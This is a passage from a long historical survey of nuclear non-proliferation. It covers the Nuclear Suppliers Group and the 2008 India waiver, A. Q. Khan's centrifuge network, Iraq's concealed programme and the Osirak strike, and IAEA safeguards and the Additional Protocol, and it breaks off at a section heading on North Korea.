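In 1975 seven exporting countries, including Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to the Indian test. Its guidelines require the buyer's government to rule out any use in nuclear explosives, which removed the ambiguity India had relied on. They cover technology as well as equipment and call for special restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, but its rules are voluntary, and each government issues its own export licences.

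These are supplier controls, export rules that nuclear exporters agree on among themselves, outside the treaty. They are in tension with the sharing promised in Article IV, because a country could now meet all its treaty obligations and still find that nobody would sell it a reprocessing plant. India, which had no claim under Article IV because it had not joined the treaty, long denounced the group as an unjust cartel. Its complaint appealed to many developing countries that were treaty members.

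The United States and Canada also helped bring Italy, Japan and South Korea into the treaty by threatening to withhold nuclear technology and materials. All three had delayed ratifying it, but did so within two years of the test. The suppliers used access to the technology much as the treaty's drafters had intended, as a reward for forgoing nuclear weapons.

Congress then tightened American law. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, a later commentary critical of India, attributes the change to anger in Congress at discovering that the government had covered up the American role in CIRUS. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act passed the House 411 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 3, and President Carter signed it in March 1978. Under the Act, countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status could receive most American nuclear exports only if IAEA safeguards covered all their peaceful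 nuclear activities. This condition, known as full-scope safeguards, closed the gap in the trigger list for American exports. It also applied to existing agreements, so the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

In 1992, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a general condition of supply. Before then, its members could sell India a reactor if India accepted inspection of that reactor alone. The new rule's effect still depended on how governments interpreted it. Russia supplied more fuel for Tarapur, arguing that a refusal would create safety risks, and China continued to build reactors in Pakistan, saying it had agreed to build them before the rule changed.

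The restrictions came too late to prevent an Indian weapons programme. On the day of the test, State Department analysts warned that two large unsafeguarded reactors already under construction could eventually produce enough plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons. India continued to develop its own reactors and fuel plants, but its civilian nuclear industry suffered from the loss of foreign fuel and equipment. The restrictions may have done more to stop countries that did not yet have a reprocessing plant or the people to run one.

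### The US-India deal and the 2008 waiver

President George W. Bush reversed the American policy in July 2005, when he and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would restore civilian nuclear trade as part of a strategic partnership. According to Hibbs, the United States saw India as a counterweight to China. The deal needed changes to American law, a new Indian safeguards agreement with the IAEA and an exception to the 1992 rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the exception in September 2008 under heavy American pressure, and Congress approved the trade agreement the following month.

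India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. It would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014 and leave the other eight and its weapons facilities outside them. It also agreed to accept an Additional Protocol, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology. CIRUS shut down in 2010 without inspectors ever having to decide whether it counted as civilian.

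The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to export trigger-list items to India for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. The group will meet to consult if a member thinks circumstances require it. The waiver does not automatically stop trade if India tests again, though American law contains its own penalties. Hibbs thinks the group is very unlikely to revoke the waiver, since that would take a consensus.

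Supporters of the deal argued that three decades of isolation had failed to disarm India and that it was better to have most of its power reactors under inspection than few. India was also a democracy with a growing need for electricity, and it had not sold bomb technology abroad. In their view, India would never join the treaty, but the waiver brought it closer to the rules that members follow.

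Critics argued that the deal rewarded India for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for access to civilian technology, but India would now have both. Imported fuel could also free India's limited domestic uranium for weapons. The commentary on CIRUS warned that the deal would encourage Iran and North Korea to turn their own civilian programmes to military use. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) later wrote that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's non-proliferation mission had been unclear since the waiver.

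Inspections seem less useful than the number of reactors suggests. Inspectors can confirm that India does not divert material from its civilian plants, but India has no need to divert any while it runs military plants that inspectors may not enter. The safeguards mainly assure exporters that their own goods do not go into bombs, an assurance Canada lacked with CIRUS. The prediction about Iran and North Korea is hard to test, because both had started their programmes long before 2005 and had other reasons to continue. The damage to the treaty's bargain is easier to see. The exporters had told treaty members and outsiders for 16 years that they required full-scope safeguards for trade, and they dropped that condition for a large country that the United States wanted as a partner.

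The expected trade has also been slow to develop. India planned 12 new power plants with American and French companies, but Hibbs found in 2024 that none had materialised, mainly because India's liability law exposed suppliers to unusual risks if an accident occurred. India repealed that law in December 2025 (India Gazette, *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*). In August 2026 the government was planning to open the nuclear sector to private and foreign investors (The Express Tribune, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*, 2026).

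### Membership bid and arsenal in 2026

India applied in 2016 to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which other countries had founded to keep nuclear technology away from it. The group discussed the application in Seoul that June but made no decision, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). China insists on criteria that would apply equally to other countries outside the treaty, including its ally Pakistan, while India wants the group to judge it on its own record. Hibbs reports that several other members also have doubts, including some that support India in public. India was still seeking support in June 2026, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach", according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Membership would give India a vote on the rules, but the waiver already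 lets it buy most of what it needs for its safeguarded reactors.

India's arsenal has continued to grow, from 180 warheads in January 2025 to about 190 a year later, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*. The warheads are designed for delivery by aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines. India has traditionally kept its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now have begun to put a small number on a submarine that makes occasional patrols. Outlook Business (2026) gives the number as 12, the first Indian warheads the annual survey has counted as deployed.

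## Pakistan and the Khan network: the spread of centrifuge designs

Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, and soon afterwards its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. Like India, Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first planned to use plutonium, and in 1973 it began negotiating with a French company for a reprocessing plant. India's 1974 nuclear test gave Pakistan a stronger motive but made exporters warier. France eventually proposed changing the plant so that its product could not be used in a weapon. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, refused. His refusal convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they backed out of the contract in 1978, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2010).

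Pakistan was working on uranium enrichment while the cancellation made the exporters' new restraint look successful. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Pakistan first enriched uranium in early April 1978. It used centrifuges based on a design that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had copied in the Netherlands. Three weeks later, in late April, the CIA judged that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away".

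### Khan's access to the designs

Khan moved to Europe to study in 1961 and earned a doctorate in Belgium in 1972. That May he joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory that worked for Urenco. Urenco was a British, West German and Dutch consortium that used centrifuges to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. The three governments nevertheless kept its designs secret, partly because the United States had insisted on secrecy in the 1960s.

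*Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, describes a series of Dutch security failures. Khan's clearance was too low for the work his employer gave him. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and could take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. A foreigner's access required approval from all three governments, but a security officer never told the joint commission that decided such cases about Khan, and the officer later had to retire.

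Khan may not have started as a spy. The British file gives no reason to think he collected information for Pakistan before 1975. Laufer, however, reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he arrived because he was asking about matters outside his work. In September 1974, four months after the Indian test, Khan wrote to Bhutto and offered his services.

FDO moved Khan away from enrichment in October 1975. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal because he had never received a proper summons. According to Laufer, American intelligence officials had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him.

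### Buying a plant in pieces

Pakistan could equip a centrifuge plant through thousands of small orders, many for goods that ordinary factories also used, whereas the French reprocessing plant depended on one contract that one government could stop. The buying began in August 1975, before Khan had left the Netherlands, when a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for inverters, which control electric motors. Pakistan also obtained 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made them.

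The exporters' trigger list covered equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, but American officials called much of what Pakistan was buying "gray area" goods. In 1987, for example, a Pakistani named Arshed Pervez tried to buy raw bars of a special steel in the United States. International controls specifically covered tubes made of this steel, but the bars needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know that they would go into an enrichment plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Control of the bars therefore depended on what the seller knew, which gave the buyer a reason to lie about their intended use.

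British customs officials noticed the purchases in 1978, too late to stop Pakistan from getting the inverters, which it soon learned to make itself. Britain banned their export and urged other countries to do the same, but West Germany insisted its existing safeguards were adequate, DefenceTalk reports. By January 1979, American intelligence believed that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme. Its analysts had been looking for a plutonium programme. They had thought a country was very unlikely to build centrifuges without giving some sign of it, and had not considered that the sign might come too late.

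Even with stolen designs, the work took years. Khan had not obtained some of the Dutch improvements that kept the centrifuges from breaking down, so his engineers had to solve that problem themselves. Bhutto gave him his own laboratory in July 1976, and Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by about 1983, or a little later according to Laufer. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's rival, developed the first weapons. Khan also acquired blueprints of a Chinese bomb in the early 1980s. The theft saved Pakistan a great deal of time, but it would have been of little use without competent engineers and steady government funding.

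### American law and the Afghan war

The Symington amendment of 1976 required the United States to cut off aid to countries outside the treaty that acquired enrichment technology without proper safeguards. President Carter's administration applied it to Pakistan in April 1979. That autumn Carter's envoy on proliferation, Gerard Smith, asked four European governments to be similarly firm and found "little enthusiasm". In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the channel for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Within weeks the American defence secretary told Chinese leaders that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being.

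After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, Congress gave Pakistan a five-year waiver. Afghanistan was the main reason, but officials also hoped that American weapons and friendship would make Pakistan feel less need for a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The officials knew that Zia was deceiving them. In 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia denied it. Walters thought Zia was either badly informed or the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had met.

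Smuggling cases made the policy harder to defend. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle out electronic switches that could trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain, his only penalty was deportation. State Department lawyers had wanted a vigorous prosecution, but an official at the government's arms control agency conceded that the department "may have been reluctant to push too hard" (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*). That September Reagan asked Zia to keep enrichment to 5 percent, without explicitly threatening to end aid. By August 1987 American officials had information that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90 percent.

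In 1985 Congress had added two more conditions. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to any government that illegally sought material for nuclear weapons in the United States, and the Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy and attempted illegal export, and on the same day Reagan certified that Pakistan had no device. In January he invoked the Solarz amendment but waived the aid cutoff. The State Department's intelligence bureau had just reported that the purchasing network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

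The severity of the penalties in the laws was part of the problem. Congressman James Leach said that the Solarz amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested smaller penalties, such as a partial cut in aid. A president who needed Pakistan's help in a war was unlikely to use the full penalty. Even the full penalty might not have stopped the programme. Officials who reviewed the policy in 1984 thought that Pakistan might get the bomb whether or not the United States ended the security relationship. Dawn reports that the United States cut off aid in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India.

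### Khan's customers

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuges with a faster model, which left Khan with surplus parts. Western intelligence agencies still thought he was buying only for Pakistan. Laufer's chronology describes four customers or intended customers, with very different degrees of certainty.

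| Country | What Khan supplied or offered | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies by 1995, and possibly drawings | When the dealings began, and whether they ended in 1991, as Pakistan maintains |
| Iraq | An offer in 1990 of a bomb design and help with enrichment | Whether the offer was genuine. Iraq apparently suspected a trap and declined |
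| North Korea | Probably old centrifuges and drawings, perhaps in exchange for missile technology | Almost everything, including the dates |
| Libya | Centrifuges, uranium in the form that centrifuges use, a bomb design, and parts towards a plant of 10,000 machines | Whether the uranium came from Pakistan or North Korea |

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes the breadth of the Khan network's offer as new, ranging from fissile material production to weapon design. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts, and reportedly paid the network more than $100 million.

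For an order of that size, Khan needed private industry. His chief lieutenant was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran had paid for one delivery with about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases. The report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes a loose group of middlemen without a rigid hierarchy. They included engineers and dealers from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain, some of whom had supplied Pakistan in the 1980s. Trading companies in Dubai forwarded the goods, which hid their origin and destination. In South Africa, investigators later found a large system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

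Many of the parts came from a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff, who believed they were working for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant took back the drawings as each part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and removed his computer's hard disk when he left. Export controls did not cover the aluminium. Malaysian nuclear experts looked at photographs of the parts and could not say for certain what they were for. The police may have wanted to clear a local company, but a customs officer would have had the same difficulty identifying the parts' purpose.

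Khan confessed on television in February 2004, saying he had acted on his own initiative, but later retracted the confession. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, though he remained under house arrest until 2009. Military personnel had travelled with Khan to North Korea, and in 1999 the government had published an advertisement that listed gas centrifuges among the nuclear goods for export. It is hard to believe that no senior official knew, but it remains unclear how much the leadership approved.

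### The BBC China and Libya's decision

Libya had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975, so its secret programme broke the treaty's rules in a way that Pakistan's did not. In late September 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a German ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). The German government and the shipping company helped divert the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials seized five containers on 4 October. They missed a sixth, which reached Libya the following March, the Mail & Guardian reports. By then Libya was cooperating, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, reported the delivery himself.

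Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials called the seizure a factor in the decision. It cannot have been the original cause, because Libya had approached Britain in March, before the invasion of Iraq, hoping to end its isolation and the sanctions against it. The seizure probably made it harder for Libya to hide part of the programme while it negotiated.

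In January 2004 an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, from Libya to Tennessee, and a ship took much more in March. Libya also handed over the bomb designs, and Russia took back highly enriched fuel it had supplied for a research reactor. Inspectors found much of the imported equipment still in its packing crates. Libya signed an Additional Protocol. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

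In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. Gaddafi had surrendered a collection of parts that his engineers could not yet use, so giving them up did not deprive him of a working deterrent. But the way he died may matter more than that to another government deciding whether to disarm.

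### Resolution 1540

Khan's network exploited the fact that the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only governments. A trader in Dubai or an engineer in Switzerland had to obey only national law, which in many countries barely covered nuclear exports. The UN Security Council tried to close this gap with Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. Every state must refuse to help non-state actors obtain these weapons, make it a crime for non-state actors to obtain them, and control sensitive materials within its territory. These controls must cover exports and goods in transit, like the centrifuge parts that passed through Dubai.

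The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all UN members, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were making law for all other countries. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour and passed its own export control law later that year.

Resolution 1540 leaves each government to decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and sets no penalty for weak ones. A committee collects national reports and helps arrange assistance, but it does not inspect. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. This definition fits the official Pakistani account, in which Khan acted alone, but he ran a government laboratory. If senior officials approved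 his sales, better policing of private companies would have dealt with only part of the problem.

### Whether export controls can still stop a centrifuge programme

Some countries may not need a supplier at all. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or goods that export rules can control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The technology has changed little while ordinary manufacturing has improved, so the technical barrier of the 1950s had largely gone by the end of the 1980s. Secret centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. Kemp therefore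 wants governments to concentrate on the fears and ambitions that make countries want a bomb.

The history of weapons programmes, however, seems to show that access to technology is not the main obstacle. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counted seven dedicated programmes that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, when access should have made them quicker, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames management, because scientists need freedom to make technical decisions and many of the later programmes belonged to rulers who bullied them or promoted the loyal over the competent. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he explains that China, though poor and isolated, tested a bomb nine years after starting because the general in charge deferred to his experts. Some of the necessary skill is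 also tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and not from drawings alone. Libya bought nearly everything Khan offered but could not make it work.

Kemp and Hymans partly count different things. Kemp's 14 countries built centrifuges, but several, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Hymans follows whole weapons programmes, many of them in badly governed states, and his 17-year figure is an average of only three cases. He also gives the treaty and export controls little credit for the slowdown, because they were weak until the 1990s. Yet France's cancellation in 1978 closed Pakistan's easiest route to plutonium, so suppliers were already causing some delay by then.

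Kemp accepts part of the argument about management. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that running a research programme remains hard, that this seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that restrictions on technology can make this weakness worse. He also thinks controls still limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges. Export controls are therefore likely to work best against governments that cannot organise the work and have to buy what they need. Against more capable governments, they mostly gain time for diplomacy, and in Pakistan's case the United States spent much of that time on the war in Afghanistan.

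## Iraq: a secret weapons programme inside the treaty

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and later accepted IAEA inspections. By the 1991 Gulf War, it had spent about a decade and more than a billion dollars secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Unlike India and Pakistan, Iraq had promised to forgo nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors were visiting its main nuclear site while the work went on there.

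### What Iraq bought from France and Italy

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because it feared Israel's arsenal, the political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. It already had a small Soviet research reactor. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a type of reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a large research reactor, usually called Osirak, and a smaller one. Iraq had also approached Canada without success, partly because exporters had become more cautious after the Indian test.

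In 1979, Italy supplied a laboratory suitable for small-scale reprocessing research. The French contract included reactor fuel enriched to 93 percent, which is weapon-grade. France later tried to substitute a new fuel enriched to about 7 percent, but Iraq insisted on the original terms and received about 12 kg of the weapon-grade fuel in 1980.

These purchases were lawful. They came under safeguards, and Article IV of the treaty encouraged such trade. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, openly called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

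### The 1981 strike and the dispute over its effects

Israel first tried sabotage. Reiter writes that in April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores awaiting shipment. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, shortly before it was due to start up.

Many American and Israeli officials have credited the raid with preventing Saddam from getting nuclear weapons. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it delayed the programme by up to 15 years. On this view, without the raid Saddam might have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

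Reiter doubts that Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make about 1 kg of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between one and eight years to produce the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, and would have had to avoid detection. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and diverting enough plutonium for a bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying.

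Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, thought Iraq could evade them. Iraq had shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, saying the site was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

After the Israeli raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and eventually put him in charge of the nuclear programme. Reiter reports that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The former inspector David Albright (1997) writes in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Jafar later told inspectors the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. Jafar had also persuaded Saddam to remain in the treaty. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he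 said.

Defenders of the strike reply that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which proved too difficult to complete by 1991. Using new Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack started a secret weapons programme but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

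Much of this evidence comes from Iraqi scientists, who had reason to present their work as a response to Israel. One of them, Khidhir Hamza, wrote that Saddam had ordered a bomb in December 1979, which would mean the ambition predated the raid. But Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated. Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which could explain some of the programme's growth. The raid probably did speed up the secret work. It destroyed a reactor that was closely watched and poorly suited to making plutonium, and Iraq replaced it with plants that no inspector knew about. Messmer (2024) cited the raid as a warning about miscalculation in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*.

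### What inspectors found after the 1991 war

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to declare its whole nuclear programme and let the IAEA dismantle it. Inspectors could go anywhere and demand any document. Iraq's first declaration largely listed material the agency already knew about, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists. The declaration left out the enrichment plants and a centre for developing the weapon itself.

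The biggest surprise was Iraq's use of electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that most countries had abandoned. It sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology. Albright reports that Iraq chose it partly because the science was public and the main equipment was not on export control lists. A Yugoslav company built the first production plant under a 1987 contract.

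Iraq buried the separation equipment and then moved it between sites in convoys. When inspectors traced it to a military camp, guards held them at the front gate while trucks left from the back. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. That September inspectors obtained many documents. Iraq took most of them back for about six hours and removed those on weapon design, but the inspectors had kept enough to prove what the weapons centre was for.

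Iraq was also developing centrifuges, with extensive help from German experts between 1988 and 1990. It was still some years from success with either method, and the IAEA found that it had made no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. Albright estimates that the enrichment programme would have produced enough for a first bomb by about 1995.

Another part of the programme came to light only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the programme, left the country. Expecting him to talk, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. They showed that after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel had ordered a crash effort to build one bomb within six months from the French and Soviet reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. The fuel originally contained 39.5 kg of uranium with an average enrichment of about 84 percent, or about 33 kg of uranium-235,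 which is more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991, before Iraq had extracted any uranium from the fuel. Several inspectors thought Iraq could have finished a crude device by the end of that year if it had solved the remaining technical problems. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel and removed it from Iraq.

Routine inspections would probably have revealed the missing fuel, but perhaps too late. The risk of detection was unlikely to deter Iraq, which by late 1990 was already under an embargo and facing a war.

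### Why safeguards had missed the programme

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors checked whether a country's declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was where it was supposed to be. They did not check whether the declaration was complete. Iraq's secret enrichment programme used uranium from the country's own mines and from unreported imports, so Iraq's accounts balanced as long as it left its declared reactor fuel in place.

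Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, was Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and inspectors went there to check the research reactors and their fuel. Iraq did much of its secret research in undeclared buildings on the same site. Its scientists also separated about 5 grams of plutonium in the site's radiochemical laboratory, roughly half of it in breach of the safeguards agreement. That was far too little for a bomb, but it gave them practice in reprocessing.

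In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who led the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a general assumption that treaty members would keep their promises, and calls this a mistake of "the whole community". The agency was also partly responsible. Its agreements allowed it to request special inspections outside the usual places, but it had not used this power to search for undeclared material. Findlay, in *The IAEA, Iraq, and the Future of Non-Proliferation*, examines whether the agency's organisational culture contributed to the failure.

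After the special inspections under Resolution 687 ended in December 1998, IAEA staff continued to make ordinary safeguards visits. On one visit, they checked sealed stocks of uranium, and Iraq cooperated fully. But Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, explained that such visits could not provide the assurance the Security Council wanted.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The agency first made more use of its existing powers, for instance by requiring states to submit designs for new plants earlier. To go further, it needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 its Board approved the model Additional Protocol.

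| | Ordinary comprehensive agreement | What an Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of nuclear equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Access | Routine inspections at agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site, and other locations where the agency has questions, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site |
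| Environmental samples | Mainly at declared facilities | Other locations that the agency selects, to check for undeclared work |

Inspectors typically take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cloth. Enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles that are hard to clean away, and a laboratory can measure the uranium or plutonium in them. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a building that supposedly handles only natural uranium needs an explanation. The method proved valuable in Iraq, and Baute calls it one of the most effective tools inspectors have.

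An Additional Protocol still gives inspectors much less power than they had in Iraq after the war. The agency is not allowed to check every declaration as a matter of routine, and a country can shield commercial secrets during a visit. Sampling the air or water across a wide area would require further approval from the Board.

Baute believes that with such powers the agency would have stopped Iraq from hiding most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because inspectors were already there and could have asked to see the building next door. It is less clear that they would have found the separate enrichment plants, since they would first have needed a reason to ask about them. Satellite images and intelligence from other governments can provide that reason, but Baute notes that governments became more willing to share information only after the inspectors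 had proved themselves in Iraq.

The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the Board that 140 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force by June 2026. Iraq has had both in force since 2012. The agency does not immediately give a country with a protocol a clean result, and in its report for 2025 it was still evaluating 63 of these countries, according to the EU.

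Carlson (2026) reports that 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities accept the protocol. The exceptions include Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt and Syria. The Carnegie Endowment lists five countries that the IAEA found, after 1997, had not declared past nuclear activities. Libya and South Korea have accepted the protocol, but the other three, Egypt, Iran and Syria, have not. Participation is therefore high overall but lower among the countries that inspectors have more reason to check.

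Saudi Arabia shows how difficult it is to close this gap even when a supplier has influence. Its planned nuclear agreement with the United States does not require it to sign the protocol, although IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in September 2026 that something close to the protocol on some points was in preparation (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

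The protocol remained voluntary because the treaty obliges members only to conclude a safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board could approve a model for further inspections but could not impose it. Members could have agreed to make it compulsory, but some object. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil, which enriches uranium, opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards. South Africa wants every country to adopt the protocol but agrees that it is voluntary. A draft final document for one of the treaty's review conferences called adoption "the sovereign decision of any State".

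The objection has some basis, because the treaty's inspection duties are already unequal. Japan and the EU nevertheless describe a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together as the current verification standard. A government planning secret nuclear work has a reason to refuse a protocol.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

By the late 1990s the IAEA believed it had a consistent picture of Iraq's past programme. It had destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and removed all known weapon-usable material. In 1998 it reported no sign of remaining capability of practical significance, but warned that "some uncertainty was inevitable" in trying to prove that nothing was hidden in an entire country. Inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

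While inspectors were out of Iraq, governments had to rely on satellite images, defectors' stories and records of attempted purchases. Baute recalls that they often accepted the most pessimistic interpretation. Albright, who knew the programme well, wrote in an October 2002 revision of his study that the absence of inspectors raised "deep concern" that Iraq was making steady progress towards nuclear weapons. The American government said Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

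Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441. Inspectors again had far greater powers than an Additional Protocol provides, and they had detailed files from the 1990s on Iraqi sites, equipment and staff. According to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003), ElBaradei told the Council in January 2003 that, if Iraq cooperated, the agency should be able to give credible assurance "within the next few months" that the country had no nuclear weapons programme.

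On 7 March ElBaradei reported that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. He also reported no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. He asked for more time to finish. The inspectors left on 17 March, and the American-led invasion began three days later. Baute wrote in 2004 that the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, had found nothing after the war to contradict the agency's assessment.

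The inspectors were right that the programme had not been revived, but the governments that wanted war did not accept their findings. Iraq's long record of deception and the agency's failure in the 1980s gave those governments reason for doubt. Baute also blames poor publicity, because the agency's successes of the 1990s appeared mostly in technical reports that few politicians read. Better publicity might not have made much difference, because the case for war also rested on alleged chemical and biological weapons, which other inspectors were investigating. The agency also could not make any government wait for its results.

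## North Korea: joining, violating and leaving the treaty

North Korea hid part of its weapons programme for only a few months after inspections began in 1992, because laboratory samples contradicted what it had declared, whereas Iraq had hidden its programme from inspectors for a decade. North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years after leaving.

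### Soviet help and a home-built reactor

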